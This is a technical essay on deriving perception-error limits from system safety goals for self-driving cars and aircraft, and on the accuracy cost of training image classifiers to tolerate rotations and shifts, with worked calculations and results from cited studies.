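Camera movement and human sight can define the range of images that a classifier should classify correctly, but they don't show how much harm an error does. An aircraft that fails to detect the runway for a tenth of a second will usually land normally. Engineers can therefore also start from what the whole system must not do, such as collide, and calculate which perception errors it can tolerate.

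Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, contrasts two kinds of requirement for an aircraft that must avoid another. A tester can check "If the other aircraft is above and both are flying level, descend" on one input, because it concerns a single output. "The aircraft should not collide" applies to the closed loop, in which every output moves the aircraft and so changes the next image. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose working back in the same way for cars, from a hazard analysis to limits on perceptual uncertainty in each driving situation.

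### From deaths per hour to misses per decision

The simplest version needs only a division. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, starts from 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours of human driving in the United States. He assumes that a car on a clear motorway makes ten safety-critical decisions an hour, such as whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a person. If every miss kills someone, a car that is to be no more dangerous than a human driver may miss at most

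5.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁸

of the time, or once in 18 million decisions. For city traffic, night or snow, he assumes 100 decisions an hour, which lowers the limit to one in 180 million. Lala considers a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% excellent for machine learning, and even 0.01% is about 1,800 times too high.

But a car usually gets more than one chance to see a person. If it has to start braking somewhere within a stretch of r metres, drives at v metres per second and takes f pictures per second, it gets

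k = r · f / v

pictures, a relation that *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses to connect the safety of the car with that of its parts. With a stretch of 10 metres, a speed of 20 metres per second and 10 pictures per second, k is 5.

### Misses that last

How much those extra pictures help depends on whether the misses are consecutive. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A tracking program keeps a record of the vehicle when the detector misses it, so up to eight misses in a row have no effect. The program drops the vehicle after nine, and five more misses then lead to a crash. At 30 pictures a second, fourteen misses last less than half a second. The scenario comes with a template for safety arguments from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), designed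 to connect a vehicle's safety requirements with the performance of its perception.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found that, in simulated driving behind another vehicle, the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the share of images with a detection. The car could avoid a collision even if its detector often missed the vehicle ahead, as long as the gaps were short.

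Long gaps in detection are common because their causes, such as a dark car being against a dark wall, persist from one frame to the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives the example of a tracker that puts the probability that an object exists at 99.9% and then misses it three times. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, the probability that the object exists falls to 11%. If it allows for objects that become undetectable for a while, the probability stays at 87.5%.

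### Five pictures and one patch of glare

Take Lala's limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and suppose that the car decides by majority vote over five pictures. It then misses a person only if at least three pictures are wrong. If each picture is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is close to 10p³ when p is small. Setting it equal to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ gives a p of 0.0018, so the classifier may miss the person in 0.18% of pictures. By Lala's standard, an excellent classifier already meets this.

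If the same glare affects all five pictures, so that the classifier gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, voting doesn't help, however many pictures are taken. p then has to be 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ again, about 32,000 times lower than with independent errors.

| Pictures in the vote | Permitted misses per picture, independent errors | Permitted misses per picture, shared glare |
|---|---|---|
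| 1 | 0.0000055% | 0.0000055% |
| 5 | 0.18% | 0.0000055% |
| 15 | 4.3% | 0.0000055% |

Real errors lie between these extremes. Suppose that glare occurs in one decision in 1,000 and raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 30% per picture, and that errors during glare are independent of one another. Averaged over all pictures, the miss rate is 0.13%, below the permitted 0.18%, so a tester who measures only this average would approve the classifier. But in glare the vote fails 16.3% of the time, so the car misses the person in about one decision in 6,100, roughly 3,000 times the permitted rate.

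The requirement therefore has to treat glare as a separate case. If glare occurs in one decision in 1,000, the car can fail in at most one in 18,000 decisions with glare. Voting over pictures from the same camera is unlikely to achieve this, but adding a second kind of sensor might.

### Which detectors are good enough to avoid a collision

A formula is enough when the system only takes a vote, but not when an aircraft manoeuvres while looking for others, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) used a simulator in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*. The simulated aircraft looks for others with a camera and a neural network, and once it has detected one, a controller can order a climb or a descent. The detector and the simulated encounters come from Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, where a failure means that the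 two aircraft come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same moment.

Katz and colleagues describe the perception system by three numbers, without reference to any particular network. Two of them, x₀ and y₀, set the probability of detecting an aircraft at a distance of r metres:

P(r) = y₀ · (1 − r/x₀) for r between 200 and 1,000, and 0 otherwise.

With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000, the system has a 55% chance of detecting an aircraft 900 metres away and an 85% chance of detecting one 300 metres away. The third number, h, is the camera's horizontal field of view in degrees. Each line lies below the detection rates of a real network to make the model pessimistic. In a check with 200 encounters, the model produced more near-collisions than the two networks it represented.

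Let η stand for the three numbers together. The simulator plays out random encounters for a given η, and the share that ends in failure estimates P_fail(η). The set of acceptable perception systems is

I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ}

where γ is the risk threshold, here 0.3. Katz and colleagues tried 21 values of x₀ from 1,000 to 3,000, 21 of y₀ from 0.8 to 1.2 and 8 of h from 30 to 100 degrees. That makes 3,528 combinations, and at 10,000 encounters each, about 35 million simulations. The result is a region in three dimensions, which they show as a map of x₀ and y₀ for a field of view of 60 degrees. A developer can measure a detector's performance at each distance, draw a line below it and check whether that line falls inside the region.

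In the encounter model of Corso and colleagues, every encounter ends in a near-collision if neither aircraft manoeuvres, so a system with a failure probability below the 0.3 threshold prevents more than 70% of them. Multiplying the failure probability by the frequency of such encounters gives the risk per flight hour. If one such encounter occurred every 100,000 hours, a probability of 0.3 would mean three near-collisions per million hours. Katz and colleagues don't derive the 0.3 from an aviation rule, so the region demonstrates the method and isn't a requirement that a manufacturer could adopt.

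The lenient threshold also keeps the number of simulations manageable. The faster methods accept a combination once there is 95% confidence that its failure probability is below γ. If every failure probability is equally plausible at the start, eight encounters without a failure are enough for a γ of 0.3. A γ of one in a million would require about 3 million such encounters for each of the 3,528 combinations.

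To save simulations, Katz and colleagues use the results at one combination as evidence about its neighbours. Ten successes at one point count as somewhat fewer than ten at the next, and the program estimates from the data how far results can safely be shared. On a simpler problem, keeping a pendulum upright, the method found most of the acceptable set after 500 simulations, whereas the full grid had used 4.4 million. But at 95% confidence, up to one accepted combination in twenty may be unsafe, and these are most likely to lie near the edge of the region, so a designer should choose a point well inside it.

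In this model, the chance of a detection depends only on the field of view and the distance. The model does not account for a low sun that hides the other aircraft throughout the encounter, so the resulting region is too large wherever misses persist. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their own method assumes perception without memory, and Katz lists dependence on history as future work.

The three numbers also leave out how the danger of a miss changes during an encounter. Corso and colleagues calculated how much a miss raises the risk in each situation. A miss raises it most when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision, and hardly at all once a collision is inevitable. Training a detector on more pictures from the critical moments reduced near-collisions by 33%, or by 37% when training also penalised risky misses.

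### Perception contracts

Katz and colleagues' method yields a probability of failure. A perception contract instead aims at a proof. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, describe such contracts as capturing the errors that a system can act on without violating a safety condition. The contract M assigns to every true state x, such as the aircraft's position, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

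- Conformance: in every state and under all the stated environmental conditions, the estimate that the perception system produces lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the whole system stays safe or stable whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

An invented example shows why the permitted error depends on the state. An aircraft is x metres to the side of its intended path, and its controller steers it back at a speed proportional to the estimated offset x̂:

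dx/dt = −c · x̂, with c > 0.

To prove that the aircraft returns, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Here V = x²/2 works, since

dV/dt = −c · x · x̂.

V falls as long as x̂ has the same sign as x, so the error only has to stay smaller than the offset. At 20 metres from the path, the aircraft can tolerate an error of 19 metres because it still steers the right way. At 4 metres, the same error could steer it further from the path. The argument doesn't assume that the errors are independent, so the aircraft still returns if every estimate is wrong in the same direction, as long as each error stays within the bound.

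### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, applied this idea to a simulated automated landing. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. As in Theau and Ducoffe's system, a network finds points on the runway in the image, and the position is estimated from those points. Motion sensors supply the angles. The target is a deviation of less than 3.6 metres from the intended path. The Lyapunov function combines the errors in position and angle.

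No contract can hold in darkness, so the algorithm searches for a contract and for suitable conditions at the same time:

1. It draws random positions and conditions from the full range and records the system's estimates.
2. It fits a centre and a radius for M(x) at every position, so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside.
3. It divides the positions into small cells and calculates an upper bound on dV/dt in each cell for every estimate that the contract permits.
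4. If V might fail to fall anywhere outside the target, it removes part of the range of conditions, always keeping one standard condition, and starts again with the rest.

The limits on permitted perception error come from the landing itself. In one test, the researchers varied the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun in rendered pictures. In another, they varied light and snow in Google Earth pictures of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. In both tests, the algorithm found a contract and a matching range of conditions. The ranges have irregular shapes, so separate limits for light and sun angle would not describe them.

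An earlier version of the study, *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), shows why. It used a similar algorithm, but checked whether every path the aircraft could take stayed within a narrowing corridor. After twelve rounds, the algorithm had removed most of the conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light. It had also removed some conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare hid the points that the network detects. The same sun angles were safe in dimmer conditions, because the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

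All 30 simulated landings within the remaining conditions were safe, and 8 of the 10 outside them were unsafe. Thirty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The proof's weak point is its requirement that every estimate lie within the contract. The researchers asked for only 90% conformance and measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of the estimates conformed, which leaves about 14 violations per landing. The proof doesn't cover these violations, and 14 in a row might have made a landing unsafe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) likewise validates conformance only on data, because the perception system depends on its surroundings in complex ways. The guarantee in *VISION-SLS* (2026), another method for vision-based control, also holds only if its bound on the perception error is valid.

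### Simulators, attackers and labels

Errors in the simulator carry over to every requirement derived from it. The encounters simulated by Corso and colleagues follow straight lines. The 2025 landing study assumes a constant speed of 10 metres per second, about a seventh of an airliner's, and leaves out wind. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the danger of an image change in one driving simulator was a poor predictor of its danger in another, so a second simulator might well produce a different region of acceptable detectors.

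The sampled conditions also have to match those in use. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution stays the same after deployment. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2026) propose a controller that estimates how unfamiliar its sensor data are and adapts to the added uncertainty.

An attacker can break this assumption on purpose by shining a lamp into the camera throughout an approach, which holds one bad condition in place. A conformance of 92.4% over random conditions and probabilities of failure don't apply to that landing, because the attacker doesn't draw conditions at random. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses part of the problem by checking a controller against the worst possible sequence of errors over time. Like a contract, this check covers a persistent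 attack as long as each error stays within the assumed limits, but someone still has to show that the lamp can't push the errors beyond them.

Most work on contracts concerns position estimators, whose errors have a size that a contract can limit to a given radius. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so its contract could instead list the permitted labels for each state. Far from the runway, a landing system might accept both "visible" and "not visible", but at the height where the pilot has to decide whether to land, it would accept only the correct label. The contract would also have to limit the number of wrong labels in a row, so the state would have to include recent labels as well as the aircraft's position.

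Corso and colleagues' yes-or-no detector is closer to a classifier, but they could ignore false alarms because these don't raise the collision risk in their model. A runway classifier needs a separate limit for each type of error, because a false "not visible" may cause an unnecessary go-around, while a false "visible" may encourage a pilot to continue an approach that should end.

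## What tolerance costs in accuracy on unaltered images

Training a classifier to meet a set tolerance can make it less accurate on unaltered images. Even a small drop matters, because most products process far more unaltered images than altered ones. For rotations and shifts, the drop has ranged from zero to ten percentage points, depending on the images and the training method.

### Random copies, the worst of ten, and voting

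Engstrom and colleagues trained networks against the same rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% that they used in their attacks. With data augmentation, every training picture gets a new random rotation and shift each time it is used. Worst-of-10 training is a form of adversarial training that takes relatively little compute, though it still takes about six times as long as usual training. For each picture, the program draws ten random transformations, runs the network on all ten copies and trains it only on the copy with the highest loss.

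They also tried voting, which needs no change to training. The program classifies several copies of the input image, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and returns the most common label. Unlike randomised smoothing, voting doesn't guarantee robustness. Worst-case accuracy in the table is measured over the grid of 775 settings.

| Training | ImageNet clean | ImageNet worst-case | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst-case |
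|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| Random copies | 66.0% | 32.9% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 76.1% | 52.8% | 91.3% | 69.2% |
| Standard, with voting | 73.2% | 40.2% | 80.4% | 7.9% |
| Random copies, with voting | 72.4% | 44.5% | 92.7% | 69.7% |
| Worst of 10, with voting | 74.9% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 77.3% |

On ImageNet, random copies cost ten points of clean accuracy and gained only 1.5 points in the worst case. A formula from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, helps to explain this:

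worst-case error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right unaltered but wrong somewhere within the tolerance. They used it for norm-bounded perturbations, but it holds for any tolerance that includes the unaltered picture. Random copies reduced the boundary error from 44.5% to 33.1%, but they raised the clean error from 24.0% to 34.0%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Worst-of-10 training reduced the boundary error to 23.4% and left the clean error unchanged.

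The network trained on random copies was more accurate on randomly turned and shifted photographs (68.6%) than on unaltered ones (66.0%). Its training included almost no upright, centred pictures, which may explain the difference. The voting results support this explanation. Voting over slightly turned copies of each image raised this network's clean accuracy to 72.4%, whereas voting lowered the clean accuracy of the other two ImageNet networks. But worst-of-10 training also uses only transformed copies and doesn't reduce clean accuracy, so the lack of unaltered pictures in training can't be the whole explanation.

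Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies raised accuracy on randomly transformed ImageNet photographs by 5.2 points, from 63.4% to 68.6%, but lowered it on unaltered photographs by ten points. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if at least about two thirds of the photographs are rotated and shifted this way. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.3 points and raised it on randomly transformed ones by 31.4, so it improves overall accuracy once 4% of pictures are transformed.

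Voting works only if the network can classify the altered copies of a picture accurately. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 points, but it made the network with worst-of-10 training more accurate on both altered and unaltered pictures. The best CIFAR-10 result came from worst-of-10 training on a wider range of alterations, including rotations of up to 40 degrees, followed by voting. Accuracy was then 93.4% on unaltered pictures and 81.5% in the worst case, both higher than with standard training. On ImageNet, the wider range slightly lowered both figures.

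### When a cost is unavoidable

Better training can't remove all of the accuracy loss, because a wide enough tolerance may require two labels for the same picture. Suppose that a 6 turned upside down is exactly a 9, that both digits are equally common, and that people write them with tilts spread evenly from −10 to +10 degrees. The closest 6 and 9 lean towards each other and are 160 degrees apart. As with the arrows on road signs, the tolerance has to stay below half of this angle, 80 degrees, so that no picture needs both labels.

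The table shows the best results that any classifier could achieve, even with unlimited data and no other source of error.

| Tolerance either way | Highest possible worst-case accuracy | Highest clean accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80° | 100% | 100% |
| 82° | 80% | 100% |
| 85° to 160° | 50% | 100% |
| 165° | 50% | 75% |
| 170° or more | 50% | 50% |

At tolerances up to 85 degrees, the classifier can return "6" for anything within 90 degrees of an upright 6 and "9" for everything else. At a tolerance of 82 degrees, an attacker can rotate a digit past that 90-degree boundary if it is already tilted more than 8 degrees, as one in five digits are.

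At tolerances of 85 degrees or more, the classifier does best by protecting only one of the digits. It can return "6" over a range of angles wide enough that no permitted rotation moves a 6 outside it. An attacker can then rotate any 9 into that range, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. Clean accuracy stays perfect until the range reaches the unaltered 9s, which are all at least 170 degrees from an upright 6. At a tolerance of 165 degrees, the range has to extend to 175 degrees and includes half of the unaltered 9s. With full rotation, a classifier that protects even one digit has to return the same label at every angle, so it gets half of the unaltered digits wrong.

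Worst-case accuracy therefore falls long before clean accuracy has to. The calculation implies that tolerating rotations of up to 30 degrees, the range Engstrom and colleagues used, need not reduce clean accuracy, and on MNIST they found no reduction. Clean accuracy was 99.3% with standard training and 99.5% with either random copies or worst-of-10 training. Worst-case accuracy rose from 26.0% with standard training to 95.8% with random copies and 97.3% with worst-of-10 training. ImageNet may contain pairs of classes that a smaller rotation makes indistinguishable, but the worst-of-10 results suggest that few such pairs exist within 30 degrees.

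### Two proofs with different assumptions

A well-known argument holds that robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images even when no picture has two correct labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for norm-bounded perturbations in an artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with numbers. Each picture has a class y, either +1 or −1, and contains one strong clue to y and many weak ones, as in the artificial problem of Tramèr and Boneh. The strong clue equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak clues has a mean of 10y/√d and a standard deviation of 1.

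A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 90% of the time, and one that adds up the weak values is almost always right. But an attacker can make the weak values look exactly like those of the other class by moving each one by 20/√d, which is only 0.02 if d is a million.

An attacked picture of class +1 then differs from an unaltered picture of class −1 only in the strong value. This value is +1 in 90% of the attacked pictures and in 10% of the unaltered ones. A classifier that labels the attacked pictures correctly must therefore mislabel unaltered ones at least a ninth as often, so

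accuracy under attack ≤ 9 × clean error.

According to a proof that assumes pictures contain no clue that is both reliable and hard to alter, a classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered pictures can be right on at most 9% under attack, and more data wouldn't help. People recognise objects despite small amounts of noise, so real photographs evidently do contain such clues, though classifiers may not learn to use them.

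Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion for rotations and shifts. Their theorem groups pictures into sets, each of which contains the naturally occurring versions of one picture, such as the same house number at slightly different angles. It makes four assumptions:

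- Every picture belongs to exactly one set.
- The probability of each label is the same for every picture in a set.
- The network can represent every function that is constant on each set.
- The amount of training data is unlimited.

Under these assumptions, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest loss on unaltered pictures. This is because, if all versions of a picture have the same label probabilities, the same answer is best for all of them, so treating them alike does not increase the loss. If natural pictures also include every version in each set, then by a second part of the theorem, the best classifier for unaltered pictures has to be invariant within each set.

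The two proofs don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of change. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked picture of one class can look like an unaltered picture of the other, so the pictures don't fall into separate sets with one label each. A rotation only produces other versions of the same picture. The second assumption still fails if one of these versions has a different meaning, as when a rotated 6 becomes a 9. The theorem also applies less exactly to digital images, because interpolation blurs the rotated copies and they don't form perfectly separate sets.

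### Adding a penalty for changed answers

Yang and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L(p(x′), y) + λ · D(p(x′), p(x))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the original picture, x′ is a transformed copy, and L is the usual loss. D measures the difference between p(x) and p(x′), and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The network is therefore trained to give the correct label and nearly the same probabilities before and after the transformation.

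The tolerance and the grid of 775 settings were the same as those used by Engstrom and colleagues. SVHN consists of house numbers photographed from the street, which naturally appear at various angles. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training | SVHN clean | SVHN worst-case | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
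| Random copies | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random copies, with penalty | 96.2% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of 10 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of 10, with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |

On SVHN, clean and worst-case accuracy both rose, as the theorem predicts for images that naturally vary in angle. Training on random copies without the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The transformations were the same, so the training method must have caused that loss.

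On CIFAR-10, where most photographs are upright, the most robust classifier in the table lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. The likely causes are limited data and limited network size. The theorem doesn't explain the loss, because a large enough network with unlimited data could learn to label tilted photographs without getting worse at upright ones, even if tilted photographs never occur naturally. The worst-case figures with the penalty may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its results on the test images.

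Whether the 1.7-point loss in accuracy on unaltered images is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow's rule is to choose the classifier with the best overall accuracy. By that rule, the most robust classifier in the table is better than the standard one if more than 2.4% of images come from an attacker who searches the grid, but it is better than the one trained with worst-of-10 and no penalty only if more than 18% do.

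Yang and colleagues also trained a network with quarter turns and mirroring built into its filters. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 93.4% on unaltered pictures but only 16.9% in the worst case, because its guarantee doesn't cover angles between quarter turns. Training the same network on randomly rotated pictures raised worst-case accuracy to 71.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures only slightly, to 93.1%. This network is deeper than the ones in the table, which may account for some of its advantage on unaltered pictures.

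Tramèr and Boneh proved a further conflict between tolerance for rotation and tolerance for pixel noise. Their proof doesn't show that tolerance for rotation alone lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* found that alternating between the two kinds of altered image during training was critical for balancing the two tolerances.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

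Clean accuracy can rise on average while falling for some classes. If a test set has 43 equally common road signs and accuracy on one of them drops by 20 points, that drop lowers the average by less than half a point.

The evidence comes mainly from random resized cropping, a standard step in training image classifiers. The program cuts out a random piece covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it to full size, which teaches the network to tolerate shifts and zoom. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) reported that this raised the ImageNet accuracy of an 18-layer residual network from 63.5% to 70.1%. Yet on average it lowered accuracy for 12.3% of the classes, by as much as 22 points. Small losses could be due to chance, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, but a loss of 22 points means 11 fewer of the 50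 were classified correctly.

The damage can carry over to new tasks. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reports that adding random crops to a network's ImageNet training lowered its accuracy on one class of wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist collection from 70% to 30%. This is one extreme class, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. The paper also reports similar unfairness between classes with weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's internal settings small, so the problem isn't specific to transformed pictures.

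Bouchacourt and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the classes that lost accuracy. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) found that most of these classes are closely related to another class. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the training label "car". The network then learns to label pictures of wheels "car", and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Similarly, cropping away the first digit of a speed-limit sign would make 30 and 80 look alike.

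They sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four types:

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that often appear together | academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Classes with practically the same meaning | sunglass and sunglasses | 16% |
| Unrelated objects | bath towel and pillow | 10% |

Some of these losses aren't real errors, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if several are correct. On the 50 worst-affected classes, accuracy fell by about 5 points under the original labels, but by only 1 point when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every label that human annotators had judged plausible. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping. Even with corrected labels, 37 classes still lost more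 than 4 points, though none lost more than 11.

Kirichenko and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by changing how other classes were cropped. They argue that crops of cars, for example, cause the errors on wheels, so the cars should be cropped less tightly. Adjusting the 50 classes that gained the most wrong predictions raised accuracy on the 50 affected classes from 53.9% to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. When they instead stopped cropping the affected classes, which Balestriero and colleagues had already tried without success, accuracy on those classes fell to 43.0%.

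Cropping less for all classes raised accuracy on the affected classes more, to 59.1%, but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes another approach, which aims to limit how much augmentation widens the gap between the best and worst classes, and reports success on five image datasets.

The mechanism should apply to rotation wherever rotating an image of one class makes it look like another class, though these experiments didn't train with rotation or measure worst-case accuracy. Bouchacourt and colleagues also found that natural variation differs between classes. For fabrics such as velvet and wool, rotation best explained the differences between pictures of the same class, since fabrics have no right way up. Still, choosing transformations separately for each class didn't significantly improve their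 network's accuracy.

### Newer training methods

Some of the measured drop in accuracy may come from removing clues that would have been unreliable in use. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy on familiar data often depends on shortcuts, which robust training discourages. For example, if every cow in a collection stands on green grass, a classifier can use the green to recognise cows. Training it to tolerate changes of colour removes this clue and lowers accuracy on the test set, but the clue would have failed for a cow on a beach. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the loss in any experiment comes from shortcuts. Tolerance can also remove genuine clues, such as the orientation of a breast ultrasound.

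One way to avoid this loss is to change only features that don't affect the label. In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to alter such features, such as lighting or hairstyle in pictures of faces. They conclude that robustness to natural changes needn't reduce accuracy. The generator must not alter the features that determine the label, which is also a concern with SeFaR's edited pictures.

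*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposed training a network to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. The method divides an image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, starting each time with the region that best supports the network's answer, until the chosen regions alone give a confidence of 0.7. It then transforms the image, for example by mirroring it, and penalises the network if it ranks other regions above the corresponding ones. The method skips images that the network gets wrong or labels with low confidence.

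The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of two convolutional networks before and after this training.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ConvNeXt-B before | ConvNeXt-B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.3% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Cropped | 72.6% | 72.6% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| Rotated | 67.7% | 68.3% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| Affine warp | 77.8% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Scaled | 75.8% | 76.7% | 78.9% | 79.7% |

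Clean accuracy falls only slightly, but the benefit is also small. On average, accuracy on the transformed pictures rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, and ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse on rotated and cropped pictures. Jiao and colleagues don't compare these gains with those from the simpler, ordinary method of training on rotated and scaled copies. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy on randomly rotated and shifted ImageNet photographs by 9.8 points, although from a weaker starting point.

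The preprint also seems unfinished. Jiao and colleagues claim that a vision transformer improved under every geometric transformation, but the table they cite contains no such results, and the text still includes a reminder to insert the name of a metric. For geometric transformations, they report only average accuracies, measured on the same pictures for every network. They didn't search for the worst angle or zoom factor for each picture, so their results don't show whether the method improves worst-case accuracy.
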